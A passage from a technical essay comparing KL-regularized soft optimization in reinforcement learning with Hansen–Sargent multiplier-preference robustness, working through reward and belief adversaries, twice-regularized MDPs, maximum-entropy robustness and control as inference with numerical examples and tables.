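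Strzalecki's result that a multiplier agent's choices determine q exactly depends on the same assumption of constant value. Without it, we could move probability into the utility function, but this would not remove the belief adversary, because the adversary picks a different distortion for each action. A single state-dependent utility function, fixed in advance, cannot reproduce Ellsberg's preference for known odds whichever colour the bet is on.

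A record of outcomes can distinguish a wrong world model q from a wrong reward u, because it would show that a coin is biased but not that a score is wrong.

### How the description of outcomes moves the boundary

Even with a perfect record, we have to decide what to record. In the earlier example of a wrong score, the coin was fair but the outcome scored at 4 was worth 1.5. Suppose this is because of a side effect: half the time that the coin lands well, the action also does some damage, which makes the result worth −1 instead of 4.

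If the agent distinguishes only "lands well" and "lands badly", its probabilities are correct but its score of 4 for "lands well" is wrong, so the error is in the reward. If it distinguishes "lands well without damage", "lands well with damage" and "lands badly", it can score all three correctly at 4, −1 and 0. It then gives damage too little probability, so the error is in the world model. The risky action has a true mean of 0.75 under both descriptions.

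The choice of description affects which adversary can help. Suppose the description has three outcomes and the agent gives damage a probability of 1%. The truth then has a KL divergence of 0.64 from the agent's model, and the multiplier agent's guarantee applies with a penalty of 0.64θ. But if the agent gives damage no probability, the divergence is infinite and the belief adversary never considers the truth, so damage is unforeseen in this sense even though the description includes it.

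When there are two outcomes, the belief adversary can partly imitate the effect of damage, even though it has no information about damage. A coin that lands well with probability 0.1875 also gives the risky action a mean of 0.75, so an agent that fears a biased coin may avoid the action for the wrong reason. But no coin can push the mean below 0, so the adversary can't match the true mean of −1.5 that results when damage is worth −10.

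We can turn any reward error into a model error by adding the reward to what the agent observes at each step, as Eysenbach and Levine do in an appendix. The reward function then returns the last entry of the observation, so a change in the reward becomes a change in the transitions.

This construction needs an extra step when the adversary is penalized by KL divergence. If the agent's model is certain that an action yields a recorded reward of 1, changing the reward to any other value gives an infinite KL divergence. The agent's reference model must therefore include uncertainty about the reward first. For example, if it treats the true reward as normally distributed around the recorded one with a standard deviation of 1, shifting the mean by 1.25 gives a KL divergence of 0.78 for both the safe action and the risky one. The belief adversary then covers reward errors because a designer has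 included them in the world model.

### The translation in sequential problems

When the agent acts many times, wrong odds affect the reward only through the states that follow. Let P be the agent's transition model, let P̃ be the true one, and let V be the value function of some policy under P̃. For each action that the policy might take, the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows is

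r + γP̃V = [ r − γ(P − P̃)V ] + γPV,

where PV is short for the average of V(s') under P(s'|s,a). Averaging over the policy's actions gives V on the left. The right side is the equation for the policy's value under the original transitions P, with a different reward. Since that equation has only one solution, the policy's value under the true transitions equals its value under the agent's transitions when we subtract

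Δr(s,a) = γ Σ_s' [ P(s'|s,a) − P̃(s'|s,a) ] V(s').

This perturbation depends on V and therefore on the policy. Suppose the risky action gives no immediate reward and leads to either a good or a bad state. The agent thinks the two are equally likely, but the true probability of the good state is 0.2. Without discounting, a policy that earns 4 in the good state and 0 in the bad one has a Δr of 0.3 × 4 = 1.2. If the policy instead earns 3 in the bad state and still earns 4 in the good one, the same mistake about the odds gives a Δr of 0.3. If it earns 3 in the bad state and 0 in the good one, Δr is −0.9, so the mistake makes the agent too pessimistic.

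We can remove the dependence on the policy by letting the reward depend on the whole history. If we multiply the reward at each step by the product of the ratios P̃/P for all the transitions so far, the average of these weighted rewards under P equals the true average under P̃ for every policy. This repeats the one-step change of measure along a path, so it also requires P to give positive probability to every transition that P̃ does.

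A reward that depends only on the current state and action generally cannot make a wrong world model give the right value for every policy. Suppose there is a single state where the agent may play or quit, and each play earns 1. The agent believes that the game continues after each play with probability 1/2, but the true probability is 1/4. To get the right value under the agent's model, the reward for each play would have to be 0.667 for a policy that always plays and 0.857 for a policy that quits half the time, so no single reward works for both.

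Rewriting a wrong reward as wrong transitions again depends on a range, this time the range of values of the possible next states. If an action leads to a single state with certainty in the agent's model, no reweighting of its transitions can imitate a wrong reward for that action. If the transition errors come from the recursive belief adversary behind multiplier preferences, Δr is never negative, because that adversary only moves probability towards states with lower values. By contrast, the soft optimizer's reward adversary has to raise some rewards whenever it cuts others.

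### Uncertainty sets as regularizers

In *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021) start with a set of possible errors in the rewards and transitions, from which an adversary chooses, and ask what penalty would make an agent behave as if it faced the worst error in the set. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a sequential problem of the kind just described.) They assume that the adversary can choose the errors in each state separately, because the problem can be computationally intractable without some assumption of this kind.

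With errors in the rewards alone, the policy's worst-case value satisfies the usual equation with a penalty subtracted in each state:

max over Δr in R_s of Σ_a π(a|s) Δr(a),

where R_s is the set of possible overstatements in state s. This is the most that the adversary can take from the policy's average reward there. It depends on the policy and on nothing else that the agent computes. If R_s is a ball of radius α, so that the squares of the overstatements sum to at most α², the penalty is α‖π_s‖, where ‖π_s‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared action probabilities. This length is 1 for a policy that always takes the same action and is smallest for the uniform policy.

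In the running example, an agent with a radius of 1 or less always takes the risky action. At a radius of 2, it takes the risky action with probability 0.689. The adversary then cuts the risky reward by 1.823 and the safe one by 0.823, which leaves both actions worth 0.177. Unlike the KL adversary, this one can cut rewards without raising any. Its set therefore includes the error that the KL penalty missed at every β, an overestimate of 1.25 in the risky reward alone. The agent earns 0.828 in that case. The drawback of covering more errors is a very low guarantee of 0.177.

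Derman and colleagues also recover the KL penalty itself, but only from a set of rewards that depends on the policy. With β = 1, the set contains the rewards that reduce no action's reward by more than log(π(a)/π0(a)). The adversary's best choice is the same as before. A designer can't use this set to state in advance which errors the agent will tolerate, because the set isn't fixed until the policy is chosen.

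Errors in the transitions add a second penalty. If D(s'|a) is the amount by which the agent's model overstates the probability of reaching s' after action a, the adversary can take

max over D in P_s of γ Σ_a π(a|s) Σ_s' D(s'|a) V(s').

This is the largest average of the perturbation Δr from the previous section, and it depends on both the value function and the policy. For a ball of radius α_P, it equals γα_P‖V‖‖π_s‖. Derman and colleagues conclude that penalties that depend only on the policy account for uncertain rewards but not uncertain dynamics. They call an MDP with both penalties "twice regularized".

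When both uncertainty sets are balls, the two penalties sum to (α + γα_P‖V‖)‖π_s‖. Once we have solved the problem and know V, this is the same as the penalty for a reward ball of radius α + γα_P‖V‖ with no transition errors. Adding uncertainty about the dynamics therefore gives the same policy as enlarging the reward ball. But the right radius depends on V, so a designer cannot set it before solving the problem and has to set it again if the task changes. A designer who can bound ‖V‖ in advance could use the bound instead, which gives a penalty strong enough to cover both kinds of error, though perhaps stronger than necessary.

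The ball also includes errors that no real transition model can have. Probabilities sum to one, so the errors D(s'|a) should sum to zero over next states, but Derman and colleagues do not require this. Suppose there are two next states. ‖V‖ is 144 if their values are 104 and 100, and 4 if their values are 4 and 0, although the agent loses the same amount by confusing the two states in both cases. Requiring the errors to sum to zero would replace ‖V‖ with the length of V after subtracting its average, which is 2.83 in both cases. *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Derman, Men and colleagues, 2023) notes that a later method adds the missing constraints and yields less conservative policies, but requires more computation.

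The method also works only for small errors. To guarantee that the equations have a unique solution, the radius α_P must be less than (1 − γ)/(γ√n), where n is the number of states. With 25 states and a discount factor γ of 0.99, the limit is about 0.002.

### What the experiments with these penalties found

The main practical benefit is speed. On a 5-by-5 grid with two goals, worth 1 and 10, Derman and colleagues computed the worst-case value of the uniform policy in 0.02 seconds with the penalty. A conventional robust method, which solves a minimization problem at every update, took 54.8 seconds and found the same value. Finding the best policy took 0.03 seconds with the penalty and between 98 and 119 seconds with the conventional method. A planner that ignored the uncertainty took 0.01 seconds.

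Derman and colleagues extended the method to agents that learn without a transition model and tested these agents on changed dynamics. In a simulated Mars rover task, the agent crosses a 10-by-10 grid where a shorter path carries a greater risk of hitting a rock. The robust agent took more than two minutes to train, while the regularized and plain agents took less than four seconds. When the experimenters made the rover's moves more random than in training, the regularized and robust agents did about equally well, and both were less affected than the plain agent.

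They also trained neural-network agents on three standard control tasks, Cartpole, Acrobot and Mountaincar, and then varied physical properties such as mass and gravity. The regularized agent did about as well as the robust one, and did better when gravity changed in Mountaincar. Both performed better after the changes than the plain agent, except when the pole's mass changed in Cartpole, where all three performed similarly. A learning step took about 0.25 milliseconds for the plain agent, 0.8 for the regularized one and 7.5 for the robust one.

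The timings support the method, but the tests of robustness are harder to interpret. Each state and action had its own ball, and all the balls had the same radius, so the penalty is α + γα_P‖V‖ for every action in every state. Subtracting the same number from every reward can't change which policy is best in a task that never ends, but in a task that ends it adds a penalty for each step. Acrobot and Mountaincar already give a reward of −1 for every step before the agent reaches the goal, so a further penalty doesn't change the ranking of policies. Cartpole gives a reward of 1 for each step that the pole stays up, so its ranking also stays the same if the penalty is less than 1. The better results under changed physics in these tasks probably came from the way the agents learned, since the penalty doesn't change which policy is best.

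By contrast, a KL adversary penalizes each action according to how much V varies under that action's transition probabilities, so the penalty differs across actions even when θ is the same everywhere.

### Robustness to dynamics from an entropy bonus

Derman and colleagues' conclusion seems to conflict with the second theorem of Eysenbach and Levine, which derives robustness to changed dynamics from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, a method that penalizes only the policy. (Their first theorem, on changed rewards, is the entropy version of the reward adversary.) But to get this result, they have to change the reward. If the agent is to earn a high reward r over T steps under many possible dynamics, it should train on

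r̄(s,a) = (1/T) log r(s,a) + H(s'|s,a),

where H(s'|s,a) is the entropy of the next state under the training dynamics. The reward r must be positive, and computing r̄ requires knowing how random the dynamics are in each state, unless they are equally random everywhere.

The proof begins with the history-dependent translation, which expresses the expected return under the changed dynamics p̃ as an average under the training dynamics p, weighted by a product of ratios p̃/p. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and Jensen's inequality moves the logarithm inside the average. This gives a lower bound in which log(p/p̃) is subtracted at each step, just as a reward perturbation would be. The theorem on rewards then applies to this perturbation, with the pair of action and next state replacing the action. The penalty becomes the joint entropy of the pair, which is the entropy of the action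 plus the entropy of the next state. Maximum-entropy training supplies the action entropy, but the next-state entropy has to be included in the reward.

Taking the logarithm of r is enough to make an agent more cautious. Suppose a risky action yields a reward of 4 or 0.1 with equal probability and a safe one yields 1. The average logarithms are −0.46 and 0, so an agent that maximizes the average logarithm takes the safe action even with no entropy bonus and no doubt about the odds. Eysenbach and Levine note that earlier work on risk-averse policies often uses the same transformation.

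The theorem gives a lower bound on the worst-case return, whereas Derman and colleagues have an equality. The printed bound is exp(J + log T), where J is the maximum-entropy objective with reward r̄, and it covers all dynamics within a budget ε. It omits a constant. The proof replaces the constraint with a penalty whose multiplier is 1, and this step should subtract ε from J. The omission matters in an example with one state, two actions, one step, a reward of 1 and the uniform policy. There J is log 2, so the printed bound is 2, which exceeds the true value of 1 plus the policy's entropy, or 1.69.

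With ε subtracted, the bound holds for any budget, and for a fixed ε, maximizing J still maximizes the bound. But the bound can be very weak. In a deterministic world with four actions, the budget must be at least T log 4 before the set contains even the training dynamics. If every step in this world earns a reward of 1, a policy that nearly always takes the same action earns 10 over ten steps under the training dynamics, but the bound guarantees only about 0.00001.

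The set of dynamics also has an unusual shape. In Eysenbach and Levine's worked example, the next state is normally distributed, and the adversary may shift its mean only if it also makes the dynamics noisier. They note that the divergence would be infinite with the original variance. Hansen and colleagues' belief adversary in continuous time has the opposite restriction, since it may shift the drift but not change the size of the shocks. Eysenbach and Levine say that their set differs from the KL sets in earlier work, and that maximum-entropy training might not be robust over those sets.

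Their experiments are more encouraging than the bound. In one, a simulated robot learned to insert a peg into a hole, and after training an optimizer searched for the worst place to move the hole. For small shifts, agents with and without the entropy bonus both succeeded nearly every time. At 1.5 and 2 centimetres only the maximum-entropy agent succeeded, and at larger distances neither did. In another task, the robot learned to push a puck to a goal, and the experimenters added an obstacle after training. The standard agent had learned one route and almost always hit the obstacle, while the maximum-entropy agent used many routes and often got past it. When the experimenters instead knocked the puck aside after 20 steps, only the agent with the largest entropy coefficient handled the bigger displacements.

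Randomness alone did not explain the results. In a navigation task with costly regions, adding noise to the standard agent's moves sometimes got it around a new obstacle but also took it into the costly regions. The maximum-entropy agent moved precisely near those regions and varied its moves elsewhere. On benchmark tasks where the robots' masses changed after training, maximum-entropy agents with a large entropy coefficient performed about as well as, or better than, two methods designed for robustness, averaged over 30 episodes and five training runs. With a bigger network, one of those methods did best in one task when the mass was large.

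These results do not test the theorem directly. The experiments as described used each task's ordinary reward, without the logarithm or the entropy of the dynamics. In the navigation task the reward can be negative, and its logarithm is then undefined. A simpler explanation that fits the results is that an agent that has learned several ways to do a task is likely to have one left when something blocks the others. This helps with obstacles and moved targets, which leave some routes intact, but it would not help an agent whose transition model is wrong in the same way along every route.

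### Separate parameters for the policy and the beliefs

A designer can use separate penalties for the two kinds of doubt. In *Planning with Information-Processing Constraints and Model Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, Grau-Moya, Leibfried and colleagues (2016) apply one KL penalty to the agent for leaving its reference policy and another to an adversary that distorts the agent's beliefs.

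The agent in their model does not know the transition probabilities. For each state and action, it holds a belief μ over possible transition vectors φ, where each φ lists the probabilities of all the next states. The adversary may replace μ with another distribution over these vectors and pays ξ per unit of KL divergence. The letter is the one used earlier for the price of changing the weights on several models, because this is the same operation. The value of an action after the adversary has moved is

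W(s,a) = −ξ log E_μ[ exp( −(1/ξ) Σ_s' φ(s') [ r + γV(s') ] ) ],

and the value of a state is

V(s) = (1/β) log Σ_a π0(a|s) exp(βW(s,a)).

The first equation is the multiplier formula applied to models, and the second is the soft optimizer's equation with W in place of Q. The order matters because the adversary distorts the beliefs for each action separately, so the distortion does not depend on how often the policy takes that action. Grau-Moya and colleagues prove that repeatedly applying the two equations leads to a unique solution if rewards are bounded and γ is less than 1.

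Extreme values of β and ξ give familiar agents. When both are very large, the agent is an ordinary Bayesian planner that trusts μ. If ξ is instead close to zero, the agent plans for the worst model that μ allows. Changing the sign of ξ makes the agent optimistic, so it gives more weight to models in which things go well. Researchers use such optimism to make agents explore.

In the running example, suppose the agent considers two models of the coin equally likely. The payoff of 4 has probability 0.2 under one model and 0.8 under the other, so the coin is fair on average.

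| β | ξ | Value of the risky action after the belief adversary | Probability of the risky action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | Very large | 2 | 1 |
| Very large | 1 | 1.406 | 1 |
| Very large | Near zero | 0.8 | 0 |
| 1 | Very large | 2 | 0.731 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.406 | 0.600 |
| 1 | Near zero | 0.8 | 0.450 |

If the agent were certain that the coin is fair, ξ would make no difference, because with only one model there would be no weights to change. The adversary changes only how likely the agent thinks each model in μ is, not the probabilities within each model. It also distorts these beliefs afresh at every step, so the agent does not plan to find out which coin it has.

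With only two actions, an observer could mistake one parameter for the other. An agent with no doubt about the coin and a β of 0.406 also takes the risky action 60% of the time. Adding a third action that pays 2 for certain would distinguish the two agents. The agent with no doubt would take it as often as the risky action, since both have a mean of 2 and the reference policy treats them alike. The agent with β = 1 and ξ = 1 would take it 1.81 times as often as the risky action. Lowering ξ changes the values only of actions whose odds are in doubt, whereas a lower β makes an agent less sensitive to every difference in value.

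Grau-Moya and colleagues, like Ortega and Lee, interpret the penalty on the policy as a limit on computation. We can also rewrite the penalty as a reward adversary, in which case the agent faces two adversaries at once. With β = 1 and ξ = 1, the belief adversary lowers the value of the risky action from 2 to 1.406 and cannot change the value of the safe one. The reward adversary then subtracts 0.183 from the risky action and adds 0.224 to the safe one, which leaves both with a value of 1.224.

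## Where the comparison with Hansen–Sargent robustness misleads

Grau-Moya and colleagues need two parameters because their agent faces two adversaries. If soft optimization were itself a form of Hansen–Sargent robustness, we might expect one parameter to be enough. The argument that it is such a form goes like this:

- Multiplier preferences and the soft optimizer's objective both contain a KL penalty.
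- Each is equivalent to a game against an adversary.
- An agent that does as well as possible against an adversary is robust to the errors that the adversary can introduce.
- A soft optimizer is therefore robust to errors in its world model.

The argument's premises are true, but its conclusion also requires the soft optimizer's adversary to introduce errors in the world model, and the adversary behind the policy penalty changes only rewards. A defender of the argument can reply that the difference is only in the labels.

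### The best case for the argument

Ortega and Lee, who list Hansen and Sargent's work among the sources of their objective, give a reason to accept that reply. An agent that plans ahead works backwards through a tree of its own choices and the environment's. It summarizes each choice by one number: the maximum if the chooser is on its side, the average if the choice is random, and the minimum if the chooser is an opponent. Ortega and Lee conclude that what matters for planning is how the result of a choice contributes to the agent's objective, regardless of whether the agent makes the choice.

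One formula covers all three cases. For a number k other than zero, let

F(k) = (1/k) log E[exp(k × value)].

This is the free energy formula with k in place of β. Its value is close to the minimum when k is very negative, the average when k is near zero, and the maximum when k is very large. If we average over actions under π0 and set k = β, we get the soft optimizer's value. If we average over outcomes under q and set k = −1/θ, we get the multiplier agent's value.

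*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) treats distrust of a model and random choice within a single theory. It applies the formula to model uncertainty in Ellsberg's experiment, which has a known and an unknown urn. Ortega and colleagues suggest that people may hold an ordinary model of the unknown urn but discount its value because they distrust the model, which corresponds to a negative k. Someone who knows and trusts the experimenter might instead value the unknown urn more highly, which corresponds to a positive k. They also show how randomness can protect an agent. An opponent can exploit an agent that inspects its options in a fixed order by rearranging them, and inspecting them in random order removes this weakness.

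This is all correct as an account of the formula, but the formula leaves k open at each choice. The soft optimizer sets k to β at its own choices and to zero at the environment's. Setting k to zero means averaging under q, as an agent does when it trusts its model completely. A multiplier agent instead needs a negative k at the environment's choices. So who makes a choice is irrelevant only once k is fixed, and we usually fix k according to who makes the choice.

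*“Certainty Equivalence” and “Model Uncertainty”* (Hansen and Sargent, 2004) studies problems with quadratic rewards, linear dynamics and normally distributed shocks, in which an agent can first work out the best action for any given future and then forecast the future. An agent that distrusts its model carries out the first step exactly as a trusting agent does, and changes only the forecast. A soft optimizer instead makes ordinary forecasts and then softens its choice of action.

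The KL penalty on a policy does not require doubt about the world model or the reward, since an agent that knows both perfectly might still run out of time to search. Ortega and colleagues derive the penalty from search effort. Their agent draws options at random until it hits a target set, which takes 1/p draws on average if the target has probability p. They require the measure of effort to depend continuously on p, to be higher for smaller targets, and to add up when the agent narrows its search in stages. Only a multiple of −log p satisfies all three requirements, and a KL penalty follows when the agent's final choice is still uncertain.

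Brekelmans and colleagues propose only that an agent can translate uncertainty about its reward into regularization, and they consider this especially relevant when the agent learns its reward from demonstrations or human preferences. The argument's stronger claim about world models implies that a soft optimizer should respond to changes in a problem roughly as a multiplier agent does.

### When outcomes are certain

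Suppose the risky action always gives a reward of 2 and the safe action always gives 1. The belief adversary then cannot change the value of either action, so the multiplier agent chooses the one with reward 2 for every θ. The soft optimizer with β = 1 chooses it with probability 0.731, the same as when a coin determined the reward, because its objective depends only on mean rewards. Its randomization therefore cannot be a response to doubt about the coin.

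Hansen and Sargent's paper adds the qualification that robustness can make an agent act more strongly. Suppose a quantity starts at 1, an agent adds a push a, and a shock then moves the quantity to 1 + a + fε, where ε is standard normal and f sets the size of the shock. The agent's loss is the square of the final quantity plus the square of its push. If it trusts this model, it chooses a = −0.5. Now suppose an opponent who wants to raise the loss can shift the mean of ε by w, at a penalty of 2w², which corresponds to θ = 4. Net of the penalty, the opponent's best shift multiplies the (1 + a)² term in the agent's loss by 2/(2 − f²). With f = 1, the agent therefore pushes harder, choosing a = −0.667.

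The agent makes the same choice if we remove the random shock but still let the opponent move the quantity by fw under the same penalty. Hansen and Sargent prove this for their whole class of problems. A robust agent can therefore guard against errors when nothing is random, provided we penalize the opponent's interference by its size instead of by KL divergence. But this agent still picks one push, whereas the soft optimizer randomizes.

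A soft optimizer can also gain some practical protection in a deterministic task without an adversary. Eysenbach and Levine point out that an agent with a random policy experiences disturbances during training because its own actions are noisy. In one of their simulations, a robot arm learned to press a button using several poses. When the experimenters moved the box holding the button, some poses still worked. A multiplier agent that was certain of its model would have had no reason to learn more than one pose.

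### Spread in outcomes and spread in rewards

For large θ, a multiplier agent values an action at approximately

E_q[u|a] − Var_q(u|a)/(2θ).

For small β, the soft optimizer's best value is approximately

E_π0[r] + (β/2) Var_π0(r).

The multiplier agent loses value when an action's outcomes are more spread out, whereas the soft optimizer gains value when the mean rewards of different actions are more spread out. In the running example, the mean rewards are 1 and 2, with an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25 under π0. With β = 1, the approximation gives 1.625 and the exact value is 1.620. If the mean rewards were 0 and 3, the average would be the same, but the exact value would be 2.36.

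The signs differ because the agent can respond to differences in value between actions by moving towards the better ones, but it has to accept whatever outcome an action produces. If the risky action paid 5 or −1 instead of 4 or 0, its mean would still be 2. The multiplier agent with θ = 1 would value it at −0.309 instead of 0.675, while the soft optimizer's policy would stay the same.

The pushing example shows this too. An agent that doesn't doubt its model chooses −0.5 for every shock size, because the shock adds f² to the expected loss whatever the agent does. Herbert Simon and Henri Theil established this property for such problems in the 1950s. With an opponent, the agent instead chooses −0.533 when f = 0.5 and −0.667 when f = 1. The soft optimizer's distribution over pushes never depends on f, because subtracting the same number from every reward leaves its policy unchanged.

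Even the theorem that best supports robustness to dynamics uses a modified reward that favours the kind of spread a multiplier agent avoids. Eysenbach and Levine explain that the next-state entropy in their modified reward draws the agent towards states with random dynamics, which should be harder for an adversary to exploit. If we count the result of the coin as the next state, the entropy term adds log 2, about 0.69, to the reward of the risky action and nothing to that of the safe one.

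Both agents are cautious compared with a plain maximizer. The soft optimizer's value is always at most the highest mean reward, which is the value a plain maximizer expects. The soft optimizer is still optimistic compared with the reference policy.

### Optimism in control as inference

A popular derivation of soft optimization treats choosing actions as statistical inference. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) adds an imaginary yes-or-no variable to each time step, which records whether the agent acted optimally. The probability of "yes" is proportional to exp(r), where r is the reward at that step. We then assume that the answer was "yes" at every step and infer what the agent probably did. The inferred probability of a trajectory of states and actions is proportional to its probability under the reference policy and the dynamics, multiplied by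 the exponential of its total reward.

In the running example, the safe action has a weight of 0.5 × e, about 1.36. The risky action has a weight of 0.25 × exp(4), about 13.65, when the payoff is 4, and 0.25 when the payoff is 0. Dividing the sum of the risky action's two weights by the total gives it a probability of 0.911, much higher than the soft optimizer's 0.731.

The difference comes from the coin. The coin is fair, but among the trajectories in which the agent takes the risky action, the payoff is 4 with probability 0.982. The inference is correct, because a good result is evidence that the coin landed well. But it is a poor guide to action, because the agent can't make the coin land well by assuming it will.

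In sequential problems, this kind of inference gives

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + log Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) exp(V(s')),

so one very good next state can outweigh many likely and terrible ones. Suppose an action pays 8 one time in a hundred and −100 otherwise. Its mean is −98.9, but its inferred value is about 3.4, and an agent that chose between this action and the safe one would take it 92% of the time. Levine describes the error as an assumption that the agent controls the dynamics as well as its actions, at a cost that depends on how far it departs from the true dynamics.

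This is the multiplier formula with a negative θ. The agent imagines a helper who is penalized for shifting the coin's odds in the agent's favor, rather than an opponent who is penalized for shifting them against it. The helper raises the probability of the payoff of 4 to 0.982, whereas the opponent with θ = 1 lowered it to 0.018.

Levine corrects this by finding the distribution over trajectories closest in KL divergence to the inferred one, with the transition probabilities fixed at P and only the policy free to vary. The dynamics terms then cancel, leaving expected reward plus the policy's entropy, and an ordinary average over next states replaces the logarithm of an exponential average. In the running example, this restores the probability of 0.731. Deterministic dynamics need no correction, because each action has only one possible result.

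The correction removes the helper without adding an opponent, so the agent trusts P completely. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) also finds a shortcoming in Levine's framework and proposes a modification, K-learning, as a more principled treatment of the statistical inference an agent needs to learn about an unknown system.

The analogy holds only for the algebra. Control as inference and multiplier preferences both tilt a model exponentially, and a modeller can turn an optimistic planner into a robust one by changing the sign of the exponent for next states. A penalty on the policy does not produce that change, so the modeller has to make it deliberately.

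### What a heavier penalty does

The coefficient of the KL term is θ for a multiplier agent and 1/β for a soft optimizer. Raising it weakens the multiplier agent's belief adversary but strengthens the soft optimizer's reward adversary. The table shows what each agent does in the running example when their coefficients are equal.

| Coefficient of the KL term | Multiplier agent's value for the risky action | Multiplier agent's choice | Soft optimizer's probability of the risky action |
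|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.069 | Safe | 0.99995 |
| 1 | 0.675 | Safe | 0.731 |
| 10 | 1.801 | Risky | 0.525 |

As the coefficient on the KL penalty rises, the multiplier agent switches to the risky action, while the soft optimizer takes it less often. They differ because the penalty in multiplier preferences applies to the opponent, so a high coefficient restrains the opponent. In soft optimization, the penalty applies to the agent and equals the loss that the reward adversary inflicts.

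The parallel is better if we compare the agents by the strength of their adversaries instead of by their coefficients. In both cases, a stronger adversary lowers the value the agent can guarantee and makes the agent more cautious. This fits Eysenbach and Levine's finding that agents become robust only with relatively large entropy coefficients.

The multiplier agent and the soft optimizer become cautious in different ways. As its adversary becomes unlimited, the multiplier agent judges each action by its worst possible outcome, so it takes the safe action. The soft optimizer moves toward the reference policy as its penalty grows, and that policy takes the risky action half the time. If the reference policy always took the risky action, the soft optimizer would too, however heavy its penalty.

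### Outcomes and actions with zero probability

Both agents are limited by their reference distributions, because KL divergence is infinite for anything the reference rules out, but the consequences for the two agents are nearly opposite.

Suppose the risky action could also lead to a loss of 1,000. If q gives this outcome zero probability, the belief adversary can't use it, so the multiplier agent ignores it. If q gives it a probability of one in a million, the action's mean falls by only 0.001, but at θ = 1 the multiplier agent values the action at about −986. So although the agent is meant to be robust to errors in its model, its valuation depends heavily on whether the model's author thought to include the disaster.

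Suppose the soft optimizer has a third action with a recorded reward of 20. If π0 never takes it, neither does the soft optimizer. If π0 takes it one time in a million and otherwise splits evenly between the safe and risky actions, the soft optimizer with β = 1 takes it 99% of the time.

If the world model q assigns zero probability to a dangerous outcome, the multiplier agent doesn't guard against it. The soft optimizer, by contrast, never takes an action to which the reference policy π0 assigns zero probability, whether that action would be dangerous or excellent. A designer worried about unforeseen outcomes would therefore want q to include as many outcomes as possible, but might want π0 to exclude actions that nobody understands.

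This gives soft optimization an advantage over multiplier preferences. If the unforeseen outcomes occur only after actions that π0 never takes, the soft optimizer avoids them without anyone describing them. This protection comes from the choice of π0, not from the adversary, and it doesn't extend to unforeseen outcomes of actions that π0 does take.

The KL penalty also keeps the soft optimizer from ruling out a bad action that π0 allows because, as Brekelmans and colleagues note, a KL-regularized policy can give an action zero probability only if the reference policy does. Suppose the third action has a reward of −5 and π0 chooses evenly among all three actions. With β = 1, the soft optimizer still takes the third action about one time in 1,500, whereas a multiplier agent never takes an action that it values below another.

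### When randomizing helps

In both games, randomizing helps only if the opponent has to move before the draw, so changing the order of moves changes the soft optimizer's policy.

A reward adversary that moves after the draw makes the largest cut it can to the action drawn, so the agent should choose the single action that maximizes

r(a) + (1/β) log π0(a).

If the environment reacts to each action, the agent takes the action that is most likely under the soft policy. With β = 1 and a π0 that takes the risky action only 20% of the time, the scores are 0.39 for the risky action and 0.78 for the safe one, so the agent always takes the safe one. The soft optimizer with the same π0 takes the risky action with probability 0.405. On this account, a designer who believes the environment reacts to each action has no reason to make the policy random.

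When the ambiguity is over beliefs, the benefit of randomizing also depends on how the outcomes of different actions are related. Suppose an agent can choose between two bets, each of which pays 4 or 0 with equal probability under its model. With θ = 1, each bet on its own is worth 0.675. The agent can toss a trusted coin to choose between them, and the opponent must set the odds before the toss.

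| How the two bets are related | Value of tossing a coin between them |
|---|---|
| Both pay 4 if the same event happens | 0.675 |
| They depend on two independent events | 1.13 |
| One pays 4 if an event happens, the other if it does not | 2 |

The opposite bets are the pair from the earlier example of uncertainty aversion, where the toss removes all dependence on the event. Mixing identical bets changes nothing. If the opponent can set the odds after seeing the toss, the mixture is worth 0.675 in all three cases.

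A soft optimizer treats all three pairs alike. Every bet has a mean of 2, so the optimizer follows the reference policy π0. If π0 is uniform, the optimizer happens to hedge the opposite bets perfectly. If π0 takes one of them 90% of the time, so does the optimizer, and a multiplier agent would value this mixture at only 1.05. The soft optimizer hedges against changes in the rewards, and the set of allowed changes is the same for all three pairs, but it has no information about which bets pay off together.

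Ortega and colleagues are right that an agent that inspects its options in random order can protect itself from an opponent who arranged them in advance. But whether the same randomization also protects the agent from errors in its world model depends on how the actions' outcomes are related.

### What data can show about the worst case

The belief adversary's worst-case model is a claim about the world, so observed outcomes can be evidence against it, as a few coin tosses can be against the model behind θ = 1.

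In Hansen and Sargent's economic example, a consumer with an uncertain income decides how much to save. If the consumer distrusts their model of income, they forecast with a distorted version of it and save more as a precaution. With numbers based on postwar American data, this distrust has exactly the same effect on saving as raising the consumer's discount factor from 0.9971 to 0.9995, so a record of saving can't distinguish a distrustful consumer from a more patient one. Asset prices can help to distinguish them, because the two consumers value risky claims to future consumption differently. The distorted model is also a complete description of how income evolves, so an economist could compare it with a record of income.

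In Hansen and Sargent's framework, the robust decision is the best one under the distorted model. The reward adversary's worst case is much less informative. It makes both actions equally good, so every policy does equally well under it, and it can't explain why the agent chose the soft one.

The worst-case rewards imply that the safe action is worth 0.62 more than its recorded reward, which a designer who can measure true value could check. The kind of audit described earlier can also support or undermine a given β. Both theories show a designer which errors to look for. But while a record of outcomes can help to set θ, setting β requires judgments of how good those outcomes were.

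### Both adversaries in the running example

With θ = 1 and β = 1, the multiplier agent always takes the safe action, while the soft optimizer takes the risky one nearly three times out of four. Neither is making a mistake, because they are uncertain about different things. The multiplier agent allows for the coin being unfair, which matters only for the risky action. The soft optimizer treats the coin as fair but allows for errors in the rewards of both actions, and the risky action still has the higher recorded mean.

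To combine the two doubts, we first let the belief adversary distort the coin, which lowers the value of the risky action to 0.675 and leaves the safe one at 1. We then apply the soft optimizer's formula to these values. The risky action gets a probability of

exp(0.675) / (exp(0.675) + exp(1)) ≈ 0.42.

| Agent | Probability of the risky action | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Plain maximizer | 1 | 2 |
| Multiplier agent, θ = 1 | 0 | 1 |
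| Soft optimizer, β = 1 | 0.731 | 1.620 |
| Both, θ = 1 and β = 1 | 0.420 | 0.851 |

This calculation assumes the belief adversary sees which action the agent has drawn. If the adversary must set the odds before the draw, the risky action's probability is almost the same, at 0.41, but the agent's value rises to 1.09.

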